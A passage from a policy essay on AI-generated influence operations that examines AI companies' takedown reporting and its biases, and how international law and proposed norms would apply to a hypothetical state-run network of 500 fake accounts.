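OpenAI's monitoring exposed China's "cyber special operations" because the company could read a user's draft work reports. The same access lets it read a journalist's notes or a dissident's plans. Companies can reduce the intrusion by letting staff read only the conversations that software has flagged, deleting the rest quickly and publishing how many accounts staff have read. Referral to the authorities needs further limits, because an activist's prompts could reach the government the activist is criticising.

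Some bans also involve activity that may not count as an influence operation. Anthropic defines an influence operation as an effort to deceive or covertly influence people, "typically" with some concealment. Its nine cases include a Russian state media employee who used Claude to write captions and headlines for broadcast. Anthropic may refuse such customers, and this one tried to hide from the company. But viewers of RT know whose channel they are watching, so the captions are closer to open propaganda than the other eight cases are. Counting open propaganda together with covert operations makes the covert ones look more numerous and better at reaching audiences.

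An account's owner may not be the person misusing it. In one hacking case Anthropic reported, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. Banning the company without contacting it first would have punished the victim of the theft.

Influence operators can abuse reporting systems to silence their critics. The Chinese user's reports to OpenAI's model describe operators filing false complaints to get dissidents removed from social media, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. A Chinese official reportedly said that operators had also given a platform documents forged to look as if they came from an American county court. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but a shared system for reporting AI users would give such operators an obvious new target. People who lose their accounts need an explanation and an appeal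 to a person who did not make the original decision.

### What companies have an interest in showing

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 affected its own interests. One attacked the data centres that its business depends on, and accounts linked to the other attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operations' own accounts, yet it published a separate report on them that contrasts "democratic AI" with "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The evidence that the operators were Chinese doesn't depend on this language. OpenAI's interests could most affect which cases it publicises. Readers can't tell how many equally small campaigns from other countries it left out.

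Access rules probably also affect which cases appear in the reports. OpenAI does not allow the use of its models from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran. A user who hides a location in one of these countries has already broken the rules, so investigators have grounds for a ban before they prove that the user deceived anyone else. They would not have those grounds against an American consultant who used the models in the same way. Operators from blocked countries may therefore be overrepresented in the reports even if investigators treat every suspicious account fairly.

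Companies also have an interest in showing that their monitoring works. Anthropic wrote that it had stopped LKM early, before the network could build a real audience. But LKM set up its sites in mid-2025 and published thousands of articles, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards. LKM may have lacked readers more because its articles didn't attract them than because Anthropic banned it.

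### Can reports teach operators?

Some operators learn from reports about themselves, as CopyCop's staff apparently did. Most published techniques are old or obvious, but the signs that exposed an operation are more sensitive, because its operators can learn from them what to fix.

Published reports can make it harder to tell whether a later operation is connected to an earlier one or imitating it. Companies could reduce this confusion by keeping some details secret, as police do with some crimes. Suppose investigators find six unusual traits in an operation, publish three and give the other three to an independent body. If a later operation has only the three published traits, its operators may well have read the report. If it has all six, it probably shares staff, files or a contractor with the first. The method works only if the traits are rare and independent of one another.

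### What a useful report would contain

To tell imitation from independent adoption, a report would need several facts that AI companies rarely publish together.

| What to report | What it would help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| The first recorded use of the technique, as well as the date of the ban | Whether the operator started before or after another operation became public |
| The tool, and when the necessary feature became available | Whether a release or price cut explains the timing |
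| Any prompt or file that mentions another operation, a news story, a course or a client's instructions | Where the operator learned the technique |
| Long prompts, templates or code that match another operation's | Whether the two share staff, files or a supplier |
| How often ordinary users doing similar work show the same trait | Whether the likeness is rare enough to mean anything |
| The number of operations checked, and how many used the technique | How common the technique is among known operators |
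| Links that investigators looked for and did not find, listed separately from those they could not check | Whether "no known connection" is a finding or a gap |
| How the case came to light | Whether a new source of tips explains an increase |

The comparison with ordinary users would probably be the most useful. Without anyone reading the conversations, software could count how many marketing accounts ask for batches of social media posts. If thousands do, finding the same habit in two actors is not evidence that they are connected.

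Comparing operators with marketers also makes dates more informative. Suppose a developer releases a voice tool in March, and in June investigators publish a report exposing an operator that used it. If marketers and other operators had both adopted the tool steadily since March, independent adoption would explain most of the spread. If marketers started in March but other operators started only after the report, and used the tool in the way it described, imitation would be more likely. Investigators would still have to check whether something else changed in June, such as the tool's price.

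Companies would need to search for this evidence before banning an account or soon after, while they still have the records. When operators run open-weight models privately, the same facts would have to come from seized computers, leaked files or former staff.

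## What the spread means for international norms

A ban by an AI company does little harm to an operator, so governments have looked to international law for a stronger deterrent. Existing law clearly covers attacks on voting systems but barely addresses the use of fake personas to express opinions.

A made-up case helps test each rule. One country's intelligence service runs 500 accounts on X whose supposed owners live in another country. In the month before an election there, a hosted AI model writes comments for the accounts that praise one candidate and criticise another. The operators don't hack anything, threaten anyone or give false voting dates. Investigators have proved who the operators are.

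### Intervention and coercion

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they believe they must. One of these rules forbids a state from intervening in another's affairs. The International Court of Justice defined the offence in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. An intervention is unlawful if it concerns something a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and involves coercion. Interference in an election clearly meets the first condition, so the dispute is over whether it is coercive.

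CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, a worked example from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes almost the same case. Candidates face trolling before an election from new accounts that nobody can link to real people, and the analysis assumes that a foreign intelligence service is responsible. *Scenario 01* concludes that the trolling would probably not amount to coercion, but that tampering with an electronic vote count probably would.

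Governments set the threshold in different places. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* collects their official positions. The last column below applies some of these positions to the 500 accounts, a case no government has ruled on.

| Government | What it treats as prohibited | Would the 500 accounts break the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark (2023) | Acts designed to have a decisive impact, as opposed to influence or persuasion | Probably not |
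| Czech Republic (2024) | Acts intended to deprive a state of control over its affairs, which generally excludes propaganda | No |
| United States (2021) | Interfering with a country's ability to hold an election, or manipulating the results | Probably not |
| Germany (2021) | Among other things, inciting riots, or keeping significant groups of citizens from voting | Only if the effects were severe |
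| Costa Rica (2023) | Disinformation that misleads voters about the vote, candidates, polls or results | Possibly, if the comments were false |
| Iran (2020) | "Engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" | Yes |

Legal tests based on a campaign's effects are hard to apply. Austria, for example, would consider a campaign unlawful if it spread false corruption stories until a government resigned. Storm-1516 has spread many such stories, but researchers can seldom show that a campaign changed opinions, let alone brought down a government. The African Union's 2024 position avoids part of this problem by treating an unsuccessful attempt as unlawful too. A victim would then need to prove what the operators intended, and AI companies sometimes have the evidence. The six-part plan against Sanae Takaichi that a user gave ChatGPT is better evidence of intent than anything in the posts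 themselves.

The General Staff of Iran's armed forces issued the country's position, which is the strictest in the table. Those forces include the Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose affiliated accounts posed as Scots and Texans, so a legal statement is weak evidence of how a government behaves.

Some scholars would widen the non-intervention rule. *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* (Wheatley, 2020) argues that disinformation campaigns are coercive if their purpose is to manipulate a population's views. *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* (Corn) warns that such campaigns can disrupt a state's independent use of its core powers. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, summarises a similar argument, which includes the point that the law often regulates deception in other areas.

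The appeal to deception is the more convincing of these arguments, because covert operators and a foreign president who openly endorses a candidate both aim to change votes. But the 500 accounts may lie only about who is speaking. A voter who reads a sincere argument under a false name has lost something, though much less than one who couldn't vote. *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (Lipovský, 2024) finds that scholars still differ significantly on whether the non-intervention rule is suited to regulating such operations at all.

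### Sovereignty

Many governments, including those of Austria, Finland and Germany, think a state can break international law by violating another's sovereignty, even without coercion. Britain regards sovereignty as a general principle that does not by itself prohibit cyber operations.

The disagreement hardly matters for the 500 accounts. Even CCDCOE, which takes the stricter view, finds no violation, because propaganda doesn't interfere with government functions such as counting votes. France comes closest to a test that might cover the accounts. It wrote in 2019 that producing any effects on French territory by digital means might breach its sovereignty. A literal reading would include a comment that changed one vote, but France was writing about cyberattacks.

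A state's legal options for responding to an operation depend on whether the operation was unlawful. If it was, the state can take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be illegal. Otherwise, it can only take steps that would be legal anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

### Acts launched from a state's territory

Suppose instead that a contractor in a third country runs the 500 accounts. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights, a duty known as due diligence. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists 12 governments that consider it binding online, among them Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm.

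The host government has no duty to act until it knows, or should know, what is happening. It must then take reasonable steps, but they need not succeed. A victim could inform the government by sending it the contractor's name, accounts and domains. Published takedown reports may also be enough to inform it.

However, the duty covers only acts that violate another state's rights. If a government could lawfully post the comments itself, the host state has no clear duty to stop a contractor from posting them. Costa Rica extends the duty to disinformation campaigns that harm individuals, whether or not they violate a state's rights. China's version covers online activity that undermines "national security or interests", which could include honest criticism by an exile. The African Union limits the duty to what a state has the resources to do, since a poor country may have nobody able to investigate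 a contractor.

### Limits on the response

Human rights law restricts what the target country may do. ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, which 111 international lawyers have signed, accepts that governments must protect people from information operations. But measures that limit free expression must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose and be necessary and proportionate.

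The target government could reasonably ask X to remove the 500 accounts because they are fake. Banning their opinions would also silence citizens who sincerely hold them, and requiring everyone to post under a real name would endanger dissidents. These risks are real. IFES (2026), an organisation that supports election authorities, counts more than 105 laws on misinformation and related speech since 2011.

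The law does less to restrain the government behind the accounts. The Oxford lawyers list the duties states owe to people "within their jurisdiction", which mostly excludes voters in another country. They also write that states must not conduct information operations that violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention, but this does not settle the disputed thresholds.

### The UN's norms and its new forum

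The UN has 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour online, which a group of government experts agreed in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed. They cover topics such as attacks on critical infrastructure, software flaws and emergency response teams, but none mentions fake accounts. A later group warned in 2021 that states were increasingly using covert online information campaigns, but it added no norm against them.

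These groups were temporary. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the UN held six rounds of expert groups from 2004 and two rounds of a working group open to all members. On 5 December 2025 the General Assembly replaced them with a Global Mechanism, which Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes as the first permanent UN structure for cybersecurity in international security.

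The Global Mechanism began slowly. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that delegates ended the March 2026 session without agreeing on an agenda. Iran and Russia wanted the agenda changed to match the mandate exactly, while other delegations supported the chair's plan. The first full session took place in July, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled meetings of the thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

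The forum's five areas of work are threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with fewer resources. A delegation could raise influence operations under several of them. But confidence-building mostly means contacts between officials who respond to cyberattacks, and those officials may have no authority over propaganda.

The UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity address the subject more directly. Secretary-General António Guterres launched them in June 2024 with recommendations for governments, technology companies, advertisers and news media. The principles are not binding and are separate from the security forum.

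### European law and voluntary promises

In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for Russian activities abroad that includes information manipulation, and in December 2025 it used the regime to sanction John Mark Dougan. Sanctions can freeze a person's assets and stop them from traveling to Europe. They deter a contractor with European clients more than they deter Dougan, who lives in Russia.

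The AI Act has broader duties, and the EU has postponed only some of them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's transparency rules. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this grace period has ended. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

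The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for most uses. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the part most relevant to campaign software isn't yet in force.

The transparency rules would do little about the 500 accounts. An intelligence service that hides its identity won't label its comments, and it could argue that an employee reviewed each one. The model's provider has more reason to comply because it has paying customers in Europe, but hidden marks work poorly in short comments.

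At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, made a narrower promise to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their accord covered realistic fake audio, video and images of candidates and officials, as well as false voting information. It did not cover most written comments by invented citizens or any elections after 2024.

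In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Information Integrity Online and Elections*, about 40 democratic governments also promised not to run or sponsor certain disinformation campaigns, at home or abroad. The promise covers campaigns that wilfully spread inaccurate information with both the intent and the effect of undermining justice or democratic processes. A government could run the 500 accounts without breaking it if the comments were accurate or had no provable effect. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the coalition.

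### What governments want the rules to cover

Western governments mostly object to covert methods. The EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, and calls it "mostly non-illegal". This approach leaves people free to express almost any opinion under their own names. It also suits countries with respected broadcasters and large technology companies, which can reach foreign audiences openly.

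Russia and China use the term "information security" to cover content as well as computer systems. In 2009 they and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreed that information harmful to another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment is a threat. Russia wants binding treaties. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information security association, reports that the Russian delegation pressed for them at the July session.

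The Russian and Chinese case for a treaty is partly reasonable, because voluntary norms have not stopped covert operations and a treaty would in principle bind the United States as much as Russia. But a ban on harmful content would let governments treat accurate foreign reporting as an attack. Both countries also run covert operations against others, so their support for a treaty doesn't show that they would obey it.

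Countries targeted by several powers have different concerns. In December 2020 Facebook removed two rival groups of fake accounts active in the Central African Republic. It linked one to people associated with the French military and the other to people connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin. A rule that condemned only the Russian accounts would have been of limited use to readers in Bangui, who were seeing posts from both groups.

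The African Union's position reflects some of these interests. It applies the rule against intervention to anyone a state directs, and prohibits a state from funding or assisting others who intervene. The Union also asks for help with investigations. But several African governments restrict their critics online, and a stronger rule against foreign influence could give them an excuse to do so.

### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

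In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former officials, many of them using a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later told Muslim audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines could contain pork gelatine. A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign, and a Pentagon spokeswoman said China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus.

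In December 2020, while the campaign was running, New Zealand published a legal position that might have covered it. Its examples of possible unlawful intervention include a long, coordinated disinformation operation that significantly undermines another state's public health efforts during a pandemic. Costa Rica later took a similar view. The United States wrote in 2021 that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its people's health could break the rule against intervention, but it mentioned vaccine research and ventilators, not propaganda.

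The case is uncertain even under New Zealand's test. Many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a dengue vaccine scandal, and nobody has measured how many refused a Chinese vaccine because of the fake accounts. New Zealand also requires an intention to deprive the other state of control. The military apparently aimed to damage China's reputation, though New Zealand would allow a court to infer intent from the effects.

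Reuters did not report that the campaign used generative AI. But in 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described other covert pro-Western networks that used computer-generated faces for some of their personas. Meta later linked accounts in that investigation to people associated with the US military. American operators had therefore adopted the same technique as Russian and Iranian ones, and the availability of a free website that generated such faces is enough to explain why.

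### How spread changes the case for norms

More kinds of operators now use these techniques, but international law mainly binds states. If a single supporter of a political party produces hundreds of false stories, as the Bangladeshi operator did with Claude, the rule against intervention doesn't apply unless a state is responsible. Such cases fall under national law and the companies' own rules.

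Contractors make state responsibility harder to prove. A state is generally responsible for a private firm's actions only if it directs or controls them. A ministry that pays for "favourable coverage" and never asks how the firm gets it might escape responsibility, though the African Union's wording on funding would make that harder. No wording would help in a case like BlackCore's, where French investigators could not identify a client.

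Governments also can't verify a limit on AI the way they verify some arms treaties, because inspectors can't count personas or copies of a downloaded model as they can missile silos. A promise not to use a certain tool would be almost impossible to check, so a workable rule has to cover conduct that leaves evidence, such as payments or faked recordings of officials.

How a technique spread affects which norms might work. If operators adopt AI translation independently, because it is cheap and widely available, one government's restraint won't stop others from using it. The decision to run covert operations at all is different, because governments watch one another and use rivals' conduct to justify their own. GoLaxy cited Western information operations in its sales documents, and the vaccine campaign gave anyone making such a pitch a real example.

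Widespread use could also weaken international law, since customary rules depend partly on what states do. But states usually deny running fake accounts, and a practice that no state defends does little to establish a legal right. The denials don't prove that governments think the practice is illegal either, because a fake account is useless once its owner admits to running it.

A general treaty looks unlikely soon. Sheives and colleagues argue that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments now face fewer constraints from international institutions, and that Western governments have cut their support for democracy abroad. Their report comes from an American foundation that promotes democracy, so other governments might describe the causes differently. They also find that Russian election interference in Europe has expanded from media manipulation to include money and cyber operations.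 Existing law covers hacking better than online comments, and national party-funding rules can cover the money.

### Rules for contractors

Efforts to control commercial hacking tools offer a model for narrower rules. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of these tools, and in April 2025 more than 20 governments supported a voluntary code of practice. The code covers how states regulate the companies that sell them and how states buy and use the tools.

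The comparison between influence contractors and hacking companies works better for rules on buying than for rules on exports. A hacking company sells rare knowledge of software flaws, so a government can require a licence before the product leaves the country. An influence contractor may export only comments that it wrote with a cheap AI subscription, so customs officials would have nothing to inspect.

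Governments could promise not to hire anyone to run networks of fake personas aimed at people abroad. They could also publish their communications contracts and deny contracts to firms caught selling fake engagement. Auditors could look for payments such as the $2 million that Israel reportedly paid the firm STOIC, a payment the responsible minister denied. Police and intelligence services would probably want exceptions for undercover work, and a broad exception could allow much of what the promise was meant to prevent.

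Such a promise would least affect the Social Design Agency and GoLaxy, whose governments are unlikely to join. Members could also do the work themselves, or a banned contractor could reopen under a new name. The promise would still restrict governments that use private firms to distance themselves from operations their voters might not accept.

### A ban on impersonating officials

Governments might find it easier to agree not to impersonate each other's officials than to agree on which opinions are harmful, because all of them, including Russia and China, are potential victims of impersonation. Such a ban would cover Dark Clark's fake recording of a Ukrainian consul and Operation Overload's impersonations of European authorities. PRISONBREAK's fake BBC Persian clips would need a separate rule against impersonating news organisations.

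These cases are also easier to check than most, since the supposed speaker can deny the recording at once. But an official could falsely deny a genuine leak, so someone independent would have to examine disputed recordings. The rule would also need an exception for obvious satire, or it could cover Indian campaigners' comic videos of politicians.

A ban like this would not apply to the 500 accounts, because they impersonate nobody in particular. Its advantage is that it would cover material that can do harm within hours, such as a false emergency warning, leaving little time to trace the operator.

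### Shared attribution

Governments could also investigate operations together and publish joint findings. This would help countries that can't trace servers or payments themselves, and an accused government would have more trouble dismissing the findings as one rival's propaganda.

Joint findings are much stronger if the governments reach them independently. Suppose any one government would wrongly blame an innocent state one time in ten. If three governments examine the evidence separately, all three will make that mistake only one time in a thousand. If two of them trust the first, the risk stays at one in ten. Canada's warning about Meliorator, for example, used the same analysis as the American one, so it did little to reduce the chance of error. A joint statement should therefore list which governments checked the evidence themselves.

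Cooperation has recently become harder. In 2024 the United States signed agreements with a number of countries to counter foreign information manipulation, but in 2025 it told European governments that it was ending its agreements with them. European agencies can continue without American help, though they would lose access to evidence that requires an American warrant.

A joint group would be more credible in the Philippines or the Central African Republic if it also investigated its own members. Governments won't readily expose their own intelligence services, so outside researchers would need the right to publish findings without government approval.
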